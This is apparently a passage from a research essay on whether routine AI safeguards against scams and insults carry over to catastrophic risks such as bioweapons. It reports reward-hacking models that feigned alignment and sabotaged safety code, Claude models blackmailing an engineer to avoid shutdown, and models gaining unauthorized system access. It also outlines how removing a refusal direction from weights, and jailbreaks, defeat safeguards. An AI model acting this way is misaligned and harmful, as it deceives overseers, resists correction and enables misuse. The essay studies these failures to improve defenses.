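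Later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin suggests that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. According to their abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate later dangers and take more risks, while seeing it as a disaster that *almost* occurred can have the opposite effect. Studies of farmers also found mixed effects. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, which concerns agricultural students in Ireland, cites studies in which farmers became more cautious after a near miss, though the caution could fade, and others in which they came to feel more in control and less likely to be badly hurt.

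An AI company has something like a near miss whenever a filter catches a request that got past the model's own training. Staff can take this as proof that the filter works or as a warning that the training failed. Both are true, but if staff favor the first interpretation, a good record against scams could make the company too confident in its safeguards against weapons misuse. Formal near-miss reporting may help by requiring someone to ask what would have happened without the filter.

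### Small remedies and large ones

A safeguard could also weaken support for stronger measures by making the problem look solved. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, studied this in six experiments on climate policy. The weaker measure was a "nudge" that enrolled households in green energy plans by default, and the stronger one was a carbon tax.

In the first experiment, according to Carnegie Mellon University, more than 70% of participants supported the tax when it was the only policy on offer. Support for the tax fell to 55% when participants could also adopt the nudge. The researchers repeated the experiment with alumni of a public policy school and found the same effect. Most of the alumni also wrongly believed that the nudge would cut emissions more than the tax.

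When the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve, it no longer displaced support for the carbon tax, and Carnegie Mellon University reports that the nudge itself lost no support. Explaining that revenue from the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes also prevented the displacement.

Of the experiments described so far, this one is the closest to the worry about everyday AI safeguards, but the analogy is imperfect. The nudge and the tax were both meant to reduce emissions, so a person who overrated the nudge had a reason to think the tax unnecessary. A scam filter isn't meant to prevent a pandemic. It could still displace support for weapons safeguards among people who think of "AI safety" as one problem that companies either have or haven't dealt with, and many voters and some legislators may think this way. Engineers who work on weapons safeguards are much less likely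 to make that mistake.

Researchers could easily run an AI version of the experiment. They could ask all participants whether companies should have to test their models for weapons capabilities, but also offer half of them a law against fraudulent deepfakes. If the climate result carries over, support for testing will be lower in the group offered both, and adding a sentence that explains what the deepfake law doesn't cover should restore it.

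### What experts expect

Respondents to expert surveys know more about AI safeguards, though not necessarily about what those safeguards displace. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted over three rounds in late 2025. In a Delphi study, participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. The experts judged each risk twice, once assuming the pragmatic efforts mentioned earlier and once assuming that companies and governments add no new AI safeguards.

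The efforts lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from about 17% to 9% for misalignment. Expected severity fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. The experts evidently don't expect a broad safety effort to cause crowding out severe enough to make any risk worse than before.

The experts could hardly have said more than that, since they judged all the efforts together. The survey's organizers described "pragmatic" efforts briefly and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. An expert who imagined generous new funding had no reason to consider displacement.

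The percentages are also doubtful evidence about *rare* catastrophes. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. The organizers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some AI risks already cause more damage than that every year. A frequent harm might therefore qualify through its total damage, without any single disaster. Forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

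Experts' attention doesn't follow severity very closely either. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth when experts named their top three concerns, but twentieth in the severity ratings. The organizers suggest that some risks may stand out more to people outside their own specialty.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) is more informative about transfer because it asked about particular safeguards. In it, 76 experts rated 27 measures against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. The table lists the eight measures that did best overall and, for each, the lowest and highest share of experts across the four risks who agreed that it would reduce the risk.

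| Measure | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70% | 86% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66% | 75% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63% | 83% |
| Independent audits before release | 62% | 87% |
| Risk-focused governance, such as a board risk committee | 59% | 79% |
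| Outside limits on risk that trigger a halt | 51% | 78% |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |

Incident reporting, risk assessment and audits did well against every risk and appeared in more than 40% of the experts' preferred combinations. All three are ways of finding faults, and each can be used to find many kinds. Filters had the widest spread, at 33 percentage points, perhaps because someone has to decide in advance what a filter should block. The survey's description of filters gave malware and viral genomes as examples, so the wording may account for some of the spread.

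These ratings give some support to the hope that everyday safeguards build defenses against catastrophes, but they apply to types of measure, not particular uses of them. An expert who thinks audits work against both discrimination and biological weapons hasn't said that auditing a hiring tool makes a pandemic less likely, since the auditors would still have to check for biological risks. One expert warned that incident reporting, the most popular measure, could produce too much information. If so, reviewers might overlook a report of a serious near miss among many minor ones.

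Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. They didn't ask the experts to weigh its cost, and only 8% of the respondents worked in industry. These choices were sensible for a survey about effectiveness, but they leave out k. Each expert also had to choose the best combination of ten measures, and almost two thirds included independent audits. But the measures had no prices, so the experts didn't have to give up a weapons test to pay for an audit.

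## Experiments on AI models: does training against common harms carry over?

The experts in these surveys had to guess how much a safeguard against one harm would help against another. When the safeguard is training, researchers can test this directly by training a model in one kind of situation and seeing how it behaves in another. The results are the closest thing to a measurement of r, the fraction by which an everyday safeguard cuts the shared part of the risk.

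Much refusal training has used only conversations with users. A catastrophe could fall outside that training in two ways. A user might ask for help with something far worse than the training covered, such as making a nerve agent. Or the model might do something harmful that nobody asked for while working as an agent, using tools such as email and a code editor to finish a task on its own.

### The refusal direction

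Whether a model that has learned to refuse to write insults will also refuse to help with nerve agents depends partly on whether it uses the same internal mechanism for both. A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers called activations. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and moving that point in a particular direction makes some trait of the answer stronger or weaker. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

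To find it, they ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and subtracted the average activations for the harmless set from those for the harmful set. This gave a candidate direction v for each layer of the model and each position in the text, and they kept the one that worked best on further examples. They could then remove the direction from any activation x by calculating

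x′ = x − (x · u)u,

where u is v scaled to a length of 1. This deletes whatever part of x points along v and leaves the rest alone. They could also strengthen refusal by adding v to x.

Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and one wrote a fake exposé claiming that a president had a heroin habit. When the direction was added, the models refused harmless requests. One declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

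If one mechanism handles both defamation and nerve agents, training against the common harm may strengthen protection against the rare one, even if the developer never considered the rare one. But an attacker then has only one mechanism to break. Arditi and colleagues attacked it by editing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that the model could no longer represent the refusal direction. The edit requires no further training and no examples of harmful answers. It raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded against one Qwen model from 7% to 79%. For the largest Llama 2 model, the share after the edit was only 4% with the model's default instructions in place but 63% without them, and anyone running their own copy can leave them out.

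An attacker needs the weights to make this edit, so it is a greater threat to downloadable models than to models a company keeps on its own servers. But Arditi and colleagues also found that some text-only jailbreaks work by suppressing the same direction. A content filter outside the model doesn't depend on that direction, which is one reason to use a filter as well as safety training.

### One mechanism or several

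Two later studies, both from 2025 and summarized in *Minionese* (2026), found that refusal is more complicated. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognizing harm from the direction for refusing, and found that a model may still register a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing. The single point of failure may therefore be in refusal rather than recognition, in which case a monitor that reads activations could still catch the request.

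*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether one mechanism serves all harms. The researchers calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice and questions too vague to answer. They compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost unrelated, but the safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled the rest.

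They then removed one direction at a time and counted the requests the model no longer refused. The table gives this count as a share of the harmful requests the model normally refused.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| General harmful requests | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

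Removing the hate speech direction had little effect on refusals overall, but removing a direction calculated from a mix of all 11 kinds eliminated most of them. Joad and colleagues conclude that the models have a shared core of refusal features, with more specialized ones around it. The numbers depend a good deal on the test, though. In another of their tests, removing the general safety direction alone made refusals of harmful requests collapse.

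If this picture is right, a company that trains its model only against hate speech can't count on much protection against other harms, whereas training against a wide mixture of harms might strengthen the core. This is a guess, because Joad and colleagues edited existing models rather than training their own. None of their 11 categories is specific to weapons of mass destruction, and their largest model had about nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The evidence for the attacker's advantage is more direct, since removing one well-chosen direction disabled roughly 70% or more of refusals in each model.

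Strengthening the core can also make a model refuse harmless requests. When Joad and colleagues added any of the 11 directions at high strength, the models usually refused nearly everything. Training is a subtler intervention, but a developer who makes a model generally more inclined to refuse will probably get more false refusals.

Models also differ in what triggers a refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares four models. Refusal seemed to depend on harm in two of them and on broader moral content in one, while the fourth was unclear. If a model refuses requests because they sound immoral, training it to refuse abuse and insults might do little to make it refuse a dangerous biology question written in neutral technical language. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that categories of harm share some features,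 but that interfering with refusal features works better for some categories than for others.

### From words to actions

Refusal directions have little to do with an agent that does harm without being asked. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested whether models that behave well in conversation also behave well as agents in a simulated bank. They gave two models the same requests, sometimes as plain conversation and sometimes with a working tool for transferring money. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to get around the limit.

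Llama 3.1 never broke the rules in conversation. With the tool, it broke them or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. Asked to move $2,000 as an "internal correction", it refused when it could only talk, but with the tool it made two transfers of $1,000. Mistral 7B gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of conversations, although the abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant in text. Its rate with the tool ranged from 0% to 76%.

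These are old, fairly weak models in one invented setting, and some of the failures look more like confusion than bad intent. Llama 3.1 broke the rules in 63% of plain requests but only 12% of those that described an emergency. If pressure were causing the violations, we would expect the opposite. Still, a bank that had tested Llama 3.1 only in conversation would have badly misjudged it.

Standard tests can also fail to distinguish a dangerous agent from a safer one. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a model on each of several data sets. All the resulting models got worse by similar amounts on tests of hazardous knowledge, gender bias, toxic language and truthfulness, but they differed clearly in how often they misbehaved as agents.

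Safety training that uses agents from the start does better. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), researchers set up defenses using 55 tasks in a file system and tested them on eight unfamiliar kinds of tool, including databases and shopping sites. Attacks succeeded 41% to 63% of the time against undefended agents and 16% to 34% of the time against agents with an existing defense, MAGE. The paper's new method beat its rivals almost everywhere. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 84% of the safety gained in simulated tool tasks survived later training to be more helpful. But carrying over to new tools, or surviving further training, is a smaller step than carrying over from everyday harms to catastrophic ones.

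### Cheating on coding tasks

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers studied a more worrying failure that began with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. For instance, a model asked to write a program that passes some tests may make the testing software stop early and report success. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) took a model that had not yet had safety training and told it about such tricks in made-up documents or its instructions. They then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to them.

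The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point, it also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to. In 50% of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear well behaved while hiding its real aims. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried in 12% of cases to sabotage the code in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect.

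The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled normal conversations. The model behaved well on tests that resembled conversations but remained misaligned in agent tasks. A company could therefore have a model that passes its safety tests but still sabotages the company's code.

Three remedies worked. The first was to stop the cheating, for example by fixing the tasks. The second was to make the safety training more varied by including situations other than plain conversation. The third, and oddest, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. According to the researchers, a model that cheats against its instructions learns to associate cheating with bad conduct in general, and permission breaks that link.

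This study is strong evidence that safety training in conversation can fail to carry over when a model acts as an agent. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens, because the researchers told the model how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating was possible. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking and found no misaligned answers on their main test, although an internal feature linked to a "toxic persona" became more active. The two experiments used different models and tests, so comparing them can't establish how common the problem is.

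### Teaching reasons

Anthropic had meanwhile found a similar gap in the training of its commercial Claude 4 models. In tests built around fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether some part of the training had rewarded such behavior, but concluded that the main cause was that nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations without tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model seems to have relied on what it had learned from the internet about how AIs act, including science fiction. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

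Their first remedy was to train the model on thousands of invented dilemmas much like the tests, using only examples in which the AI behaved well. They then tried examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons. Finally they used ordinary conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to achieve a reasonable goal, and the model gives careful advice. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved afterwards, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the word fragments developers use to measure text.

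| Added training | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, good behavior only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice conversations worked as well as a set of texts 28 times larger about situations like the tests. Their quality mattered a lot. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%.

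Training for good behavior in test-like dilemmas didn't reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of misconduct, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test can be worse than having no safeguard, because it hides the symptom that would have revealed the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had some training of this kind and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

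Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably also carried over. In one experiment, the two together reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The improvement persisted through later training.

A smaller experiment in the same work is the most relevant to everyday safeguards. The researchers added varied instructions and descriptions of unneeded tools to ordinary training conversations in which users make harmful requests, leaving the requests themselves unchanged. With these additions, misbehavior on the dilemma tests fell somewhat faster during training. So a company can make its routine safety training slightly more useful in rare situations, at very little cost, by deliberately adding this kind of variety.

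OpenAI researchers came closer to testing whether work on common failures helps elsewhere. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual training with realistic conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. In one, a user wants to write about a herbal treatment for a bowel disease but can't find the clinical study that the model mentioned earlier. To answer well, the model has to admit that the study can't be verified and withdraw the claim. On 44 of 53 evaluations, the new model did better than one that had the same amount of standard training. Even when all the added conversations were about health, the model improved on tests of deception and reward hacking unrelated to health.

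Invented medical evidence is a common harm, and deception by an AI system is part of many catastrophe scenarios, so this is some of the best evidence for a positive r. The result may depend heavily on the model and the data. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker ones on others. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

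Fixes for particular failures can also work in some conditions they weren't developed for. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten common problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't optimized for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, though these were all new tests of the same problems.

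Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, where the obvious remedy generalized poorly and the researchers found better ones by trying many data sets. They judged those data sets largely by the same three tests, so the best ones may have done better partly by luck, although the separate audits make it unlikely that luck explains all of the difference.

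On those tests, the advice conversations removed about 95% of the misbehavior. But 0.95 would be the wrong value of r for everyday safeguards, because the researchers designed the conversations to fix rare, serious misbehavior. The conversations Anthropic had previously used to teach Claude to refuse harmful requests had not removed that misbehavior. Transfer seems to come mainly when developers vary the situations and teach reasons, and a team concerned only with reducing the number of scams has little incentive to do either.

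### Outside the laboratory

A model could pass every one of these tests and still cause a disaster. If it behaves well in all of 1,000 independent trials, its true rate of misbehavior could be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At a million uses a day, that would be about 3,000 failures daily. This calculation also assumes that real use resembles the trials. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful actions in situations their tests don't cover, and they don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

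Models are getting better at recognizing tests, which further weakens such results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and use as well as giving them fixed tests. Monitors often rely on the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. If developers penalize bad written reasoning, a model may learn to leave out the reasoning but keep the bad behavior.

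Small research models may be too weak to show the behavior that matters. A nine-billion-parameter model that helps with a weapons request probably can't help much, and one that schemes will probably do it badly. Finding that refusal has a shared core in such models doesn't establish that a far more capable model has one, or that its core covers plans no human has thought of.

Real incidents provide some evidence on this question. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security evaluations, after an outside contractor's test environment mistakenly gave them internet access. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, so the cases show little about how well those safeguards work. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly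 to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had found both tendencies in tests of earlier models and described them in published reports, but its training had not removed them.

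## Filters, monitoring and red-teaming in deployed AI systems

Because training leaves gaps like these, AI companies also put content filters around their models. A company that already has a filter for insults and fraud could try using it for biological weapons as well.

### General filters on biology

LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports a direct test of this idea. The company, which makes software for biologists, gave 73 research tasks to six openly available filters, most of them built to screen for many kinds of harm. Experts had written 33 of the tasks to look like ordinary research while hiding a biological hazard, and the other 40 were legitimate.

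Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, at 76%, but it also blocked 55% of the legitimate work. It flagged legitimate research, including work on an Ebola vaccine, 34 times under its category for weapons of mass destruction, but flagged threats under that category only 3 times. It caught most threats under "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because they contained scripts or data files. Another filter labeled a project to control malaria mosquitoes "Sexual Content".

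LatchBio told the two filters that accept a written policy to look for help with biological weapons, but this wasn't enough to fix the problem. gpt-oss-safeguard still caught only 8 of the 33 threats, and Mistral's Shieldstral gave the threats a lower average danger score than the legitimate work.

This was a hard test, since even a biologist might have to study some of the tasks to find the hazard. The filters would probably do better against someone who asked directly for a weapon. But a company that relied on one of them to stop a careful attacker would get little protection unless it also blocked about half of legitimate biology.

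### A filter trained from written rules

Anthropic built filters specifically for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers start with a "constitution", here a list of forbidden and permitted topics, not the document about Claude's character. For chemical weapons, forbidden topics include purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted topics include high-school chemistry. A model without safety training writes example questions and answers for both kinds of topic. Software then translates and rewords the examples and adds known kinds of jailbreak.

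The researchers train one filter on the questions and another on the answers. The second filter updates its score with every token of an answer, so it can stop a dangerous answer partway through.

Most of this method works for any subject. When the researchers made a version for chemical weapons alone, they kept the method but wrote new rules, generated new examples and reset the score at which the filters block. The researchers also used a public collection of ordinary chats, as examples of what not to block, to choose settings that would seldom interrupt innocent users.

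A company can reuse its method and harmless data, but it has to define each new danger and train the filter to catch it. Anthropic worked on better filters under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers only catastrophic risks, rather than through a team focused on scams. It has since added classifiers for high-yield explosives and for hacking. The hacking classifiers cover common crimes such as ransomware but, according to Anthropic, not ordinary fraud and scams.

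The filters worked much better than safety training alone. In automated tests about chemical weapons, 86% of jailbreaks succeeded against a model with only its usual safety training, compared with fewer than 5% when the filters were on. Sharma and colleagues also compared the layers using prompts from human attackers. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, 14% with the usual training, 2% with the question filter added and 0.5% with both filters.

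General safety training therefore stopped only about an eighth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while filters built for the purpose stopped nearly all the rest. That is a rough estimate of r for one everyday safeguard, and it's probably too low for clumsy attackers, because the prompts came from people trying to beat the filters, often by making their questions sound innocent.

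The best security result and the lowest refusal rate come from different systems. People spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, designed to block chemical weapons requests, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers tested that version with automated attacks instead of another large human trial.

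### A cheaper successor

Attackers had found weaknesses in Anthropic's older design, in which one filter saw only the question and the other only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a new filter that reads each answer together with the question. The researchers could use their existing question filter for this without special retraining, but it cost 50% more to run than the old pair.

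They cut the cost by adding a quick check. This is a linear probe, which multiplies the model's activations by learned weights and adds up the results to get a danger score. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe costs almost nothing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, and the final score is

z = 0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (filter score).

The probe and the filter tend to make different mistakes, so together they do better than either alone. But a probe reads the activations of one model, so a company would presumably have to train a new one for each model it protects.

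| System | Computing cost compared with older filters | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Filter that reads question and answer together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then larger filter | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger filter | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The savings are clearer than the gain in security. Attackers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older filters. At the older rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. No jailbreak got detailed enough answers to all eight test questions to count as universal. However, experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the version that combined a small filter with a larger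 one.

The new filters add less than 1% to running costs, down from 23.7% for the older ones, so a weapons filter and a fraud filter hardly compete for computing power. They may still compete for engineers, who have to write the rules, check the training data and fix each weakness.

### Strong in one place, weak in another

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests safeguards at several companies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than 7 hours in the second, about 40 times as long. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

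Protection against biological misuse doesn't seem to spread to other subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on AISI's safeguard tests, says his team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harms. He attributes such differences to targeted investment by companies. More capable models aren't automatically much safer either. In a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan AI, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack.

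These comparisons test whether a model that is robust on biology is also robust against other harms. Transfer in the other direction, from common harms to biology, matters most here. Work on fraud might still help with biology, but if robustness comes mainly from effort on a particular danger, a company shouldn't expect it to help much.

Weak protection elsewhere could also mean that work on weapons has crowded out work on everyday harms, but AISI offers simpler explanations. Some filters cover only one subject, and subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to block. For example, a company can refuse nearly all questions about spreading a pathogen, but not every request for help with a persuasive email.

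AISI continued to break strong systems in 2026. In February, it announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. Later, according to The Decoder, AISI's testers took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't confirm how well the final version worked. OpenAI has since trained its models to better resist jailbreaks. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

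The gap between companies is even wider. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models with the same toolkit of automated attacks and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak this way (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The estimate was less than $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the likely cost above $14,000. These figures assume a fairly unskilled attacker, so they don't conflict with AISI's success against every system.

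A model can also fail without any jailbreak, by answering a dangerous question. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of this, with 542 questions written by biologists with doctorates. Models should refuse 249 of the questions for everyone and another 149 for anyone but verified researchers. They should always answer the remaining 144. Across 52 models, refusal rates on the dangerous questions ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. The best model available for download refused fewer than half.

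SecureBio found that some models' handling of dangerous biology questions changed a lot within three months. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost 30% more of these questions after Google added a filter, without refusing more of the harmless ones. Google also made well-publicized changes to its mental health safeguards around the same time. Its improvements in both areas show at least that everyday safeguards don't always displace biological ones. Over the same months, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 got worse on the dangerous questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed.

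### What counts as breaking a model

Companies use "red-teaming" for tests with quite different standards. In tests of everyday content, a single bad answer can be a failure. Davies contrasts this standard with finding a universal jailbreak.

A filter that often fails might still prevent most attempts to build a weapon, because building one takes many steps. Suppose a weapon takes ten independent steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a good answer for each. The chance of getting good answers for all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A filter that let through 60% of requests for abusive messages would be nearly useless, because each message does harm by itself.

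| Tests | Who or what attacks | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, everyday harms | Human testers, plus difficult requests from real use | An unsafe answer or a needless refusal |
| Sharma and colleagues, weapons | People competing for bounties of up to $15,000 | Answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives |
| FAR.AI, weapons and hacking | Automated toolkit | Success on more than three quarters of the requests in a subject |
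| AISI, mainly biological misuse | Expert staff | Answers nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's, with the time needed as the score |

Red-teamers don't always need subject expertise. Anthropic invited 405 people, including academics, professional jailbreakers and newcomers, to attack its weapons filters, and used a model to judge their results. Biologists matter more for writing the questions and deciding which answers are dangerous. Automatic grading can't fully replace them. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring answers exploited the grading system and would have been much less useful to a real attacker than their scores suggested.

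Jailbreaks often work across subjects. FAR.AI estimates that $58 was enough to find an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area it tested. A team looking for ways to get fraud advice might therefore find a jailbreak that also works for weapons. To find out, it would have to try the jailbreak on weapons questions and have someone qualified judge the answers. Companies could easily make this check routine, and it may be the cheapest way for everyday red-teaming to help prevent catastrophes.

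Anthropic has proposed a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks used for hacking. The rating is based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have scored high, but it would score zero today because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

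By that standard, most embarrassing answers from a chatbot aren't serious jailbreaks, though outsiders may disagree. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its release, a claim Anthropic denied. Everyday and expert red-teaming involve some of the same skills and tools but don't yet have a common definition of success.

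### Watching accounts instead of messages

Monitoring gives the best evidence that everyday safeguards can help against severe misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. A single threat intelligence team handled scams, hacking, propaganda, surveillance and weapons. In one case, Claude played over 4,700 invented people on a group of more than 20 dating apps and talked to at least 25,000 real people. Five other cases involved biology.

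The dating-app and biology cases were both hard to detect because they resembled legitimate use. The dating apps' instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation revealed the deception, while the biology requests looked like ordinary science. In both cases, people used resellers to hide their location and get around bans, so tools that find networks of fake accounts could work against either.

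This seems to have happened in one biology case. A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter allowed it because the project focused on weakening a virus. Anthropic traced the account through internet connections it shared with a network of fake accounts that the company had already banned.

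Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins. Anthropic's specialized biology filter is meant to keep novices from making known weapons, so by design it let nearly all of this work through. But the company banned both users under an ordinary rule about who may have an account, because they had hidden their location.

The filter did more in the remaining two cases. In May 2026 it blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. That block led Anthropic to a platform serving dozens of researchers, some with links to military institutions. In the other case, a researcher planned to adapt bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's stronger models would have blocked the work, so the researcher used older ones that could give mostly clerical help.

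Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it can't say whether stopping them made a pandemic less likely. It chose which cases to publish, and those cases don't show how many others it missed. Bans don't always last. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days and began sending sensitive questions to companies with looser rules.

In hacking, too, monitoring one company's accounts can disrupt an attacker and improve that company's filters, but it can't stop a method from spreading. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a spying campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group used Claude to carry out autonomous attacks. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same approach among every type of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Anyone can now download software that does much of the same work.

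According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can refuse a broader range of ambiguous requests from users whom the company's monitoring has flagged as possibly high risk. If a history of fraud counts towards that flag, anti-fraud work would directly strengthen protection against weapons misuse.

### The biologists who get refused

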